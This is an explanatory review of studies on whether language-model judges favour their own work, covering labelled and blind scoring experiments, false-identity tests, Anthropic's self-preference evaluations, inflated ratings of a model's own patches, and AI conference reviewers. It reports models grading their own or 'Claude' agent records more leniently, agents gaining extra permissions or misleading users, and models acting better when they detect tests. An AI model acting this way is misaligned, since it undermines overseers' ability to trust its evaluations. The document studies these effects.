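The labels had less effect when the judges rated posts on separate qualities. Those scores moved by at most 12 percentage points, mostly in ratings of how informative a post was, while the share of first choices moved by up to 50 points. The study used only ten titles and no significance tests, so the smaller shifts may be due to chance. But it shows that a label with a real model's name combines information about whether the work is the judge's own with what the judge associates with that name.

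### Selections without a writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as well as the names. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fixed pool of 200 story constraints, each a sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times. No stories were written, so the judges scored only the 300 selections.

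Since every model chose from the same sentences, no selection contains a model's own phrasing. The choices still differ enough between models that a simple classifier, which compares a selection with the five most similar ones, identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent, and two of its typical selections shared about 11 or 12 of the 20 constraints. Two selections by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three, while random picking would give two.

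In the first experiment, the judges did not know who had made each selection. Each of the ten models scored all 300 selections three times, on a scale from 1 to 7, for originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether there is a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another).

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave other models' selections. The gap was statistically reliable for three of them: Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Two other judges scored their own selections lower by a statistically reliable margin: Grok 4.3 (0.67 points) and the smaller of two Qwen models (0.90).

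These gaps don't take account of how good the selections were. Kimi had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + strength of the model that chose + strength of this selection + bonus if the judge chose it

Suppose the overall average is 4.5, a judge usually scores 0.5 points above other judges, and its own selections usually score 0.8 points above other models' selections. The judge should then give a typical selection of its own 5.8. If it does, the bonus is zero, even though the judge scores its own work well above everyone else's. If it gives 6.1, the bonus is 0.3.

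With all ten judges, the estimated bonus was 0.181 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two, the estimated bonus was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The only remaining reliable effect was on originality, where judges scored their own selections 0.133 points lower.

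Excluding judges after collecting the data is justified here because the regression can make a judge that treats everyone alike appear biased. If a judge gives everything a 6 and other judges score its selections a full point below average, the regression predicts that it will give its own selections a 5. The regression then counts the actual 6 as a one-point bonus. The coin-flipping judge of the previous section appeared biased for the same reason. The two excluded judges probably had this effect, since their raw gaps were close to zero (0.04 and −0.08) but removing them eliminated almost all of the bonus.

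The researchers also kept all ten judges and let the bonus vary by judge. The average was again 0.181, but the confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so the average was no longer reliably above zero. The bonuses varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some judges may still overrate their own selections while others underrate theirs. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of spread among judges of ordinary answers.

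Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity account. They argue that each model has a characteristic way of choosing, so its own selections should be the most familiar to it, and it should therefore have preferred them. But they did not measure perplexity, and a judge may find a shuffled list of sentences written by someone else about equally predictable no matter who picked them. They also suggest that recognition played no part because the judges could not identify their own selections, but they did not test this either. The experiment does establish that once writing style is removed, a model's preferences in story elements do not on average lead it to overrate its own choices.

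### "Your own selection"

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two could differ by at most 0.25 points overall and one point on any criterion. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times with a prompt describing it as "your own selection" and three times with one attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. No prompt named a model, so a judge could not rely on a reputation such as Claude's.

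The average scores, across all ten judges, were as follows.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. The true source made a difference of 0.02 points, which is not reliably different from zero. Separating the two effects required both true and false labels. Judges gave their own work 4.92 and their rivals' work 4.48 when the labels were true, so a study using only true labels would conclude that judges favour their own work. They would seem to favour their rivals if all the labels were false, because their own work then scored 4.50 and their rivals' 4.91.

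The label changed scores on all four criteria, with larger effects on dimensionality (0.57 points) and originality (0.53) than on tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). Leaving out the two judges that hardly distinguished between selections raised the overall effect slightly, to 0.47.

Scores might differ between the two labels because judges raise the scores of work labelled as theirs, lower the scores of work labelled as someone else's, or both. To find out which, the researchers compared each labelled score with the same judge's earlier blind scores.

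| Judge | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

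All ten judges scored a selection higher when they believed it was their own. Six raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered their scores for "other" selections by a larger amount. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek reliably raised only the "own" scores, GPT-5.5 lowered only the "other" scores, and Llama lowered both.

This breakdown is less certain than the 0.43, because the blind and labelled prompts differ in more than the label. In an example that Chae and colleagues print, only the labelled prompt includes the information that the constraints were chosen as the most useful for writing a story. If that information makes judges stricter, it would lower the numbers in both columns, which could explain Llama's result but not the difference between the columns.

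The wording may also lead a judge to defend what it takes to be its own decision, since it is told that it picked these constraints earlier as the most useful ones. And a judge that marks down work by "another language model" may score language models' work lower in general. GPT-5.5 gave no extra credit to selections labelled as its own, so its result looks more like a penalty for others' work than a preference for its own. A third label, such as "a human editor", would help to separate these explanations. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which judges ranked experts' work above other people's, and people's work above language models'. If the 2026 judges share that ranking, part of the 0.43 is a penalty for work by language models, which a judge does not apply to its own work.

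### The same labels on research proposals

Judges are rarely asked to score lists of story constraints, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with full-length research proposals. Ten models each wrote three proposals on each of three topics, for a total of 90. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges first scored them blind, from 1 to 10, using a review form from an earlier study of AI-generated research ideas. The researchers then made 85 pairs, each matching a proposal by the judge with one by another model whose blind overall score was within 0.5 points, and attached the same nameless labels as before.

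| Criterion | Effect of labelling a proposal as the judge's own |
|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 |
| Novelty | +0.244 |
| Excitement | +0.206 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 (not reliable) |
| Feasibility | −0.116 |

Who had actually written a proposal again made no reliable difference to its score. Telling the judge who wrote it had a smaller effect than with the story constraints. The overall score shifted by 0.2 points, or about 2% of the scoring range, compared with about 7% in the main experiment. A shift of that size would seldom change the outcome for a clearly good or clearly bad proposal, but it could decide between two that are nearly equal.

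Simple favouritism should raise every score, so it doesn't easily explain the drop in feasibility. The judges rated proposals labelled as their own as newer and more exciting but harder to carry out. Reviewers often see those qualities as going together, so the label may have changed how the judges classified a proposal as well as how much they favoured it. The feasibility result is also the weakest of the four reliable ones (p = 0.016), and with five criteria tested, it could be a chance finding.

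In both experiments, the judge is told outright who made the work. A judge in ordinary use is rarely told this, though it may get a hint, for example when the work is its own earlier reply in the same conversation. Chae and colleagues did not test such hints or tasks with a correct answer.

### Giving the judge a false identity

Researchers can also keep the work the same and change what the judge is told about itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, did this with a word-association task adapted from psychology. The model receives a list of good words, such as "love" and "wonderful", and bad words, such as "hate" and "terrible". After each word it writes one of two names, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". The score is the share of words it assigns in its own favour, meaning good words to its own name and bad words to the rival's. A score of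 0.5 means no preference.

On the public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 0.87 and 0.98. But when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through its API, the interface for programmers, it scored 0.513 against Claude and 0.527 against Gemini, no different from chance.

They traced the difference to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation. On the website, OpenAI's system prompt apparently begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT. API requests include no such line unless the programmer adds one, and the model may not be able to identify itself. When asked which version of Claude they were, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash said they were Claude 2.0.

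This let the researchers use a single line in the system prompt to tell each model either its true identity or that it was the rival. The scores below measure each model's preference for its true name.

| Model and rival | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
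| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

The models favoured the identity they were assigned. When told it was Gemini, GPT-4o gave almost every good word to Gemini. The one partial exception was Gemini when told it was ChatGPT, which stopped favouring its own name but did not start favouring ChatGPT's. The researchers had also asked the models to pair the names with words such as "me" and "they", and the results may explain this exception. When told it was Claude, Gemini paired the "me" words almost entirely with Claude. When told it was ChatGPT, it divided them nearly evenly between the two names (0.444), so it seems to have only half accepted the new identity.

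Models told that they were "Kingo", an invented model, also favoured Kingo and its invented developer, Ramp AI. Neither name can have had a reputation, so the preference must have come from the assigned identity. Models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) also preferred their own names when told their true identity, and being told a false one weakened or reversed the preference.

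Lehr and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that merely mentioning a name makes the model more positive about it. They tried the line "You are not ChatGPT", which contains the same name, but it often increased the preference for the rival. The second is that the model is playing a role to please the user. They added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model playing a role would follow it. Gemini's bias did not change, and GPT-4o's fell only slightly.

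The second check is weaker than the first. The model has to put a name after every word, and an instruction to be neutral doesn't explain how to do that fairly. A model playing ChatGPT could stay in that role while trying to be neutral. In another test, with no assigned identity, the models paired good words with "me" and "myself" and bad words with "not me" and "them". The researchers interpret this as a basic association between self and good. It could also reflect how people use these words, since "not me" contains a negation and writers often use "them" for outsiders.

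The forced choice may also exaggerate the preferences. A model that only slightly prefers one name can still choose it every time, which would give a score close to 1. In tasks where the models could express degrees of preference, the differences were much smaller.

In those tasks, the models gave advice on three invented decisions. In the first, they rated a candidate for a marketing job who praised one model and dismissed another. In the other two, they rated security software and a medical chatbot built on one model or its rival. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the job candidate 5.17 out of 7 if the candidate praised GPT and 4.98 if the candidate praised Gemini. When it was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. Across the three decisions, the models reliably favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The gap was often less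 than a quarter of a point. The largest, about 0.55, came from GPT-4o judging the medical chatbot after being told it was Gemini.

These experiments measure how a model treats a name it takes to be its own, and none of them involves work that the judge produced. The preference shifted to a rival after one line of text, which bears on whether it reflects any lasting interest. If a judge does not know its own name, it cannot learn from a correct name label that the work is its own. When Gemini rejected posts labelled "Gemini" in the blog-post study, it may have taken them for another model's work. The label "your own selection" avoids this problem because the judge can understand it without knowing its name.

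### Anthropic's tests of self-preferential bias

Anthropic checks its models for what it calls self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to knowingly choose options that favour itself when it should be neutral. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with that model in 2025, describes two tests. In one, Claude picks the best of several AI models from a table of benchmark scores. In the other, it picks its favourite among poems attributed to different models. The testers varied which model's name appeared with which scores or poem. They also ran control versions that replaced the names with code names, and measured how much more likely Claude was to pick an option when it could see that the option was its own.

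With benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly biased towards itself and Claude Sonnet 4 much more so, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were biased against themselves. With poems, all four favoured the poem labelled with their own name, Sonnet 4.5 the least. As in the experiment with story constraints, the label had more influence when the judgement left more room for taste. The code names control for differences in the quality of the poems but not for reputation, so a model that rates Claude's poetry highly in general would produce the same result.

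*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. It is Anthropic's open-source tool for measuring a behaviour that a researcher describes in words. One model interprets the description, invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, plays them through with the model under test, and scores the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. The final measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

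Each scenario for self-preferential bias is a single request for the model under test to make a subjective decision where one option is its own. It might have to choose the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of them supposedly its own. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 scenarios on each of 16 models from various developers. In a separate comparison of four Claude models, Bloom's ranking matched the system card's, with Sonnet 4.5 again the least biased.

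They then varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it answered. More reasoning generally lowered the bias, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. The bias fell because Sonnet 4 more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly over the options. A developer who needs a fair ranking would get an incomplete one, though a refusal makes the problem visible. This remedy also requires the model to identify which option is its own, so it can't help with blind judging, where any bias has to come from the text.

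Bloom's figures are rougher than those from a fixed experiment. They count how often a model favours itself, without subtracting how often it would have picked the same option anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the conversations and was also one of the four Claude models in the comparison, though its scores agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations covering a range of behaviours (a correlation of 0.86). Some models also detected that they were being tested. In two-turn conversations with Sonnet 4.5, those with more signs of this tended to show less bias, so its low rate may partly result from it behaving better when it detects a test.

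The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test based on a task that Anthropic gives Claude in practice. Claude models grade records of an AI agent at work. In some records the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt labels each record as the work of Claude or of another frontier model, and the graders score how safe the behaviour was. A small Claude-type model, different from all the graders, actually produced every record, so no grader could be recognising its own work.

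Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards records when told they came from Claude, especially if the system prompt also identified it as Claude. Lehr and colleagues likewise found that a model favours a name more when told the name is its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured "Claude" records by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not reliably different from zero.

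## Models that rate work they have just produced

Even without a label, a model can tell that it wrote something from where the text appears in the conversation. When a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and then asks how good the fix is, the fix is in one of the model's own earlier turns. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, find that models tend to rate their work more generously in this setting than when the same work appears in a new conversation.

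### Fresh contexts and continuing conversations

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, called its context, with markers that show which turns belong to the user and which to the model. In nearly all experiments so far, researchers gave the judge a fresh context by opening a new conversation and pasting the work into the user's turn.

In a continuing conversation, the work being rated appears in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues test two versions of this setup. In the "previous turn" version, the model produces the work, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the user asks for the work and the rating together, and the model gives both in one reply.

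Researchers can also insert text the model didn't write into its earlier turn, as if it had. This lets them vary where the work appears in the conversation independently of who wrote it.

### Ratings of software patches

The main experiment uses SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software projects. A model reads an issue and the relevant files, writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and rates the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Tests run on the patched code determine whether the patch counts as correct. The researchers chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

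AUROC measures the quality of the ratings as the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ratings score 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

Equal leniency toward all patches can't explain this drop, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose two passing patches get 8 and 9 and two failing ones get 3 and 7. Each passing patch is rated above each failing one, so the AUROC is 1, and adding a point to every rating wouldn't change it. But if only the failing patches' ratings rise by two points, to 5 and 9, the AUROC falls to 0.625. Khullar and colleagues found that the inflation was mainly in the ratings of wrong patches.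 This may be partly because correct patches already had high ratings, which left little room for an increase.

A familiar style or a shared misunderstanding doesn't explain the drop on its own either, since both are also present in the fresh context. The 0.99 shows that the model could tell its good patches from its bad ones when the user supplied them.

The researchers are inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. According to the caption of their plot, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 rated them, but in the text they name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout. If the caption is right, GPT-5 scored 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89 on its own patches, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both kinds of continuing conversation. Either way, one model gave all three sets of ratings of its own work, so the effect of the context holds.

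The comparison between a model's own work and another's is less reliable. If the judge changed along with the author, the difference may arise because Claude Sonnet 4 is less prone to inflation than GPT-5. The same-turn figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is also puzzling, because the researchers say elsewhere that they present no such results for reasoning models, as they could not insert another model's work into the same turn.

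Better evidence comes from a larger comparison in which the models rated one another's patches. Ratings rose most between the fresh context and the continuing conversation when the judge had written the patch itself, and otherwise they often rose little or not at all. However, the researchers write in their appendix that they told the judge when the work came from a different model. If they did so here, ratings of other models' patches may have risen less because the judge was told who wrote them, not because of who actually did.

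The researchers found a similar tendency when models rated the risk of insecure code and of actions by AI agents.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it answered, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested this on risk ratings of insecure code, not on correctness. More reasoning had made the same model favour itself less in Anthropic's Bloom tests, but in those tests it could see which option was its own and could decline to judge.

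### Errors that a model leaves in its own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took errors that the models had not made, placed the same error in either the user's turn or the model's own turn, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, followed by "The answer is 3." The model corrected that sentence when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply there when the sentence was in its own turn.

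Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as a share:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

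Tsui's experiment doesn't test judging, because nobody asks the model whether the answer is right. When the error is in its own turn, the model is continuing its text and has to interrupt itself to make a correction, whereas when the error is in the user's turn, it starts a new reply to a claim. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the role from the position of the turn, and he limits his conclusion to the text's role in the conversation, without extending it to authorship.

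He traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. These results suggest that the models with the blind spot had learned to continue from what they had written, which they could do without rating it highly.

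The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many real errors models could correct in their own work. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's turn, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer.

A habit of carrying on without reconsidering explains the inflated patch ratings less well. In the previous-turn version, the user explicitly asks for a rating in a new turn, which should give the model the same opportunity to reconsider that "Wait" does. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, but its ratings apparently rose too. Tsui's models also overlooked errors they had never made, whereas patch ratings rose mainly when the judge had written the patch. In another test by Khullar and colleagues, the researchers supplied the essays, and seven of ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the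 essay as their own.

Another possible explanation is commitment to an earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes models that were more confident in their first answer when it remained visible in the context, and less likely to change it after receiving opposing advice. Further tests indicated that the models were not just copying the visible answer. This fits the patch ratings, where the patch appears in the model's context as something it has already submitted.

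### Accepting a correction

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to work they have just produced, as they might if they overrate it, and found no such resistance. Their tasks come with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke at least one instruction, and for each draft they found one edit that, according to the program, fixed a violation without breaking another instruction.

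The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A second model made the same decision in a fresh context, with the text neutrally labeled "a draft response". The researchers used four models, repeated each decision three times, and compared how often the drafting model and the second model rejected an edit that the program had approved.

| Model that wrote the draft | Drafts | Rejections by the author | Rejections by a fresh model |
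|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Models that had written the work rejected good edits less often than fresh models did, by 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more). Taken at face value, this result allows for only a small amount of resistance to good edits. But the fresh model always came from a different family, and rejection rates were similar across the four author models but varied widely across the fresh models, so comparison with a strict fresh model could hide an author model's resistance. Guey and Bougault acknowledge this problem. Using a fresh copy of the author model would have avoided it. Khullar and colleagues did compare each model with itself.

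When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always cited a flaw in it (38 of 39 cases). One objected that adding a required name spoiled the rhymes of a limerick. Such objections may be correct, since the program checks only the listed instructions. But they may also justify a decision that had some other cause, so they are weak evidence that the authors were impartial.

The two studies can both be right, because they set different tasks. A model rating a patch has to find the error itself, while a model reading a proposed edit to its draft has the error pointed out. The editing study also used weaker models than GPT-5 and instructions simple enough to check at a glance. Accepting an edit doesn't show how highly the model rated its original draft, so a model could overrate its draft and still accept a good correction.

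The evidence on finding errors is also mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors and found no reliable difference between a single review in the original session and one in a fresh session.

### Ten rounds of self-refinement

In an earlier study, *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences into English, list the errors in their translations and revise them, for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the existing translation. Each minor error subtracted one point and each major error five, and scores ran from −25 to a perfect 0. The bias is the model's score minus the true score.

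A graduate student scored 50 first-draft translations from Yoruba and 50 from the tenth round for each of three models. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student saw no measurable improvement in any model's translations.

In one case, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 and the human rater both scored this translation −11. After two rewordings, the meaning was still wrong and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 raised its score to a perfect 0.

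Xu and colleagues conclude that self-refinement amplifies the bias, but keeping the highest-scoring version would inflate the scores even if the judge didn't favour its own work. Suppose all versions of a translation are equally good, and the judge's score for each is off by a random amount between −5 and 5 points. Under that rule, the expected bias is 0 for the first draft and about 4.2 points after ten revisions. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, the bias also grew with the number of versions. When Llama 2 7B chose the translation it rated highest from several of its own, its bias was 14.1 points with four to choose from and 20.9 with 32.

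Selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, before any revision. That bias may partly reflect difficulty with Yoruba, which would lead a judge to miss errors in anyone's translation. To test for a preference for the models' own style, Xu and colleagues had the models paraphrase another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the originals too low, but every model's bias rose after paraphrasing. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models scored them as better.

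The model saw only the latest version or feedback at each of the ten rounds, so the growth in bias isn't an effect of a long conversation. When feedback came instead from a program with access to a correct translation, the bias was lower and the translations improved on an automatic measure. These are benefits of accurate feedback, and they don't show that simply having a different author give the feedback would have helped.

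### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a judge that it wrote something is enough to produce the bias. They placed insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the judge had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. A model's average risk ratings under these prompts typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Its ratings shifted much more when it had written the patch earlier in the conversation. The researchers conclude that stating authorship doesn't reliably produce the bias.

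Khullar and colleagues' numbers are closer to those of Chae and colleagues than the seemingly contradictory conclusions suggest. Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own selection" reliably raised scores, by about 0.7 points for story constraints and 0.2 for research proposals when converted to a scale of 0 to 10. The differences "within 0.5" that Khullar and colleagues reported could include an effect as large as the one on proposals. Chae and colleagues designed their study to detect small differences, whereas Khullar and colleagues were comparing the labels with a much larger effect. Stated authorship can therefore have a real effect that is still small compared with that of implied authorship.

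The effect on story constraints still looks larger than the effect on patches, and the difference in task is a likely reason. In Anthropic's tests, labels also had more influence on matters of taste, whereas an insecure patch contains a specific flaw that a competent judge can find. Guey and Bougault's first pilot study is consistent with this. They varied only the label, and two models accepted 44.3% of the good edits when the prompt said "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% when it attributed the draft to another AI model. But the pilot covered only 11 drafts, and the models rejected many edits for duplicating one another. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers, so there is no direct comparison.

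Another difference is that the prompts about story constraints gave the judge a past decision to defend, while those about patches stated only who had produced the code. The studies also have no judges in common. Khullar and colleagues used models released in 2024 and 2025, and most in the other study came out in 2026, so newer models may respond more strongly to labels.

None of this explains why a model's own earlier turn influences its rating so much more than a statement of authorship does. The model may recognise its patch, as Khullar and colleagues suspect. Or the patch may be so predictable to the model, and fit so well in its earlier turn, that the model continues in the same vein without identifying an author. To separate these explanations, researchers could put another model's patch in the judge's earlier turn, choosing one that the judge finds as predictable as its own. If the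 rating rose equally, recognition would not be needed to explain the effect. They could also leave the judge's own patch in its earlier turn and have the user say, falsely, that another model wrote it. This would show whether a statement can override the authorship that the conversation implies.

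## AI reviewers scoring papers written with AI

Machine-learning conferences have begun using language models as reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI 2026 attached an AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 fully reviewed papers, and that the people deciding on the papers could read it. Many authors also write with language models, so a model now often judges text that a model helped to produce. A 2025 simulation found that AI reviewers strongly favour papers written by AI, but a 2026 analysis of real reviews attributes most of the apparent favour to something else.

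### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, started with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They gave each paper's keywords to a research agent, a program that guides language models through writing a paper. DeepSeek-R1 proposed ideas based on earlier literature, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paper section by section in ICLR's format. The agent planned experiments but predicted their results instead of running them, because real experiments would have taken too long and required more programming skill than the models had.

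DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the papers by both kinds of author, playing every role in the review itself. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, an author replied, and the reviewers scored it again. An area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews, then gave a seventh score. A paper was accepted if the seven scores averaged at least 6. One paper received 6, 4 and 5 in the first round, 6, 5 and 5 in the second, and 5 from the area chair. It averaged 5.14 and was rejected.

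Li and colleagues first checked this procedure on 100 real submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. It matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores. They chose only rejected papers with human scores of 4 or less and accepted papers with scores of 6 or more, so the check left out the borderline papers that are hardest to decide.

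In the simulation, the AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. An AI paper beat the human paper with the same keywords in 66% of cases, lost in 26% and tied in 8%. The review agent accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. A gap of 0.28 points in average score led to this large difference in acceptance because the threshold of 6 lies between the two averages and many papers scored close to it.

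To find out whether the AI papers were better, the researchers asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. Two people judged each pair without being told who had written the papers. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. They favored the human papers even though the researchers had removed those papers' figures and appendices to hide who wrote them.

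This check is small. The percentages correspond to 17 judgments against 10, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study. The 15 pairs were also the ones where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI paper, so they can't show how often it was wrong across all 100. They do show that people did not share the AI reviewer's preference in the cases where that preference was strongest.

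The invented results further complicate the comparison, because an agent that predicts its results can produce numbers that support every claim, while people have to report what they found. A reviewer that sees only the finished text may reasonably rate the tidier evidence higher. The higher score would then reward fabrication the reviewer could not detect, rather than writing style.

### A taste for polish and an aversion to criticism

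Li and colleagues trace the AI reviewers' scores to two biases, one of which concerns style. The AI papers were shorter than the human ones (about 4,600 words versus 5,500), with shorter sentences, longer words and a much more varied vocabulary. Some of these features correlated with higher scores across all 200 papers.

To test this more directly, Li and colleagues had a language model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the wording but keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, close to that of the accepted papers, and moved most of the style measures towards those of the AI papers. Polishing can also make a paper clearer, which a reviewer should reward, and the researchers did not ask people to rate the polished versions. Still, the gain is nearly as large as the original gap between AI and human papers, even though the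 underlying research stayed the same. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) cites two other studies in which rewording or restyling a paper swayed AI reviewers.

The other bias is against critical statements. Human papers with more words such as "risk", "bias" and "failure" in their abstracts received lower scores. AI papers with more of these words received higher scores, perhaps because their abstracts kept a positive tone even when they discussed problems.

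Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmit them, for up to five rounds. Every AI paper was accepted within two rounds, but 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five. These often dealt with risks, biases or limitations. The researchers describe them as valuable work that the AI reviewer underrated, but ICLR's own reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10, and the researchers mention only one that was accepted, at ICLR 2024. The human scores are therefore only weak evidence that the AI reviewer was wrong about the rest.

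After revision, the average score of the rejected human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02, and that of the rejected AI papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Part of the increase probably reflects better papers, since two annotators agreed that the revisions had addressed many of the reviewers' complaints. But papers selected for a low score tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them, and a revision by DeepSeek-V3 also adds DeepSeek's style.

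### Reviewers from other developers

If DeepSeek-R1 favoured the AI papers because they came from its own model family, models from other developers should favour them less. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews for three of the ten topics, using other models as reviewers.

| Reviewer | Human papers | AI papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
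| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three reviewers with reported scores rated the AI papers higher. DeepSeek-R1's gap is almost the same as the average of the other two, so these figures show no sign of an extra bonus for its own model family. The researchers say the pattern also held for Qwen 3, but they report its scores only for revised papers, which it rated higher than the originals.

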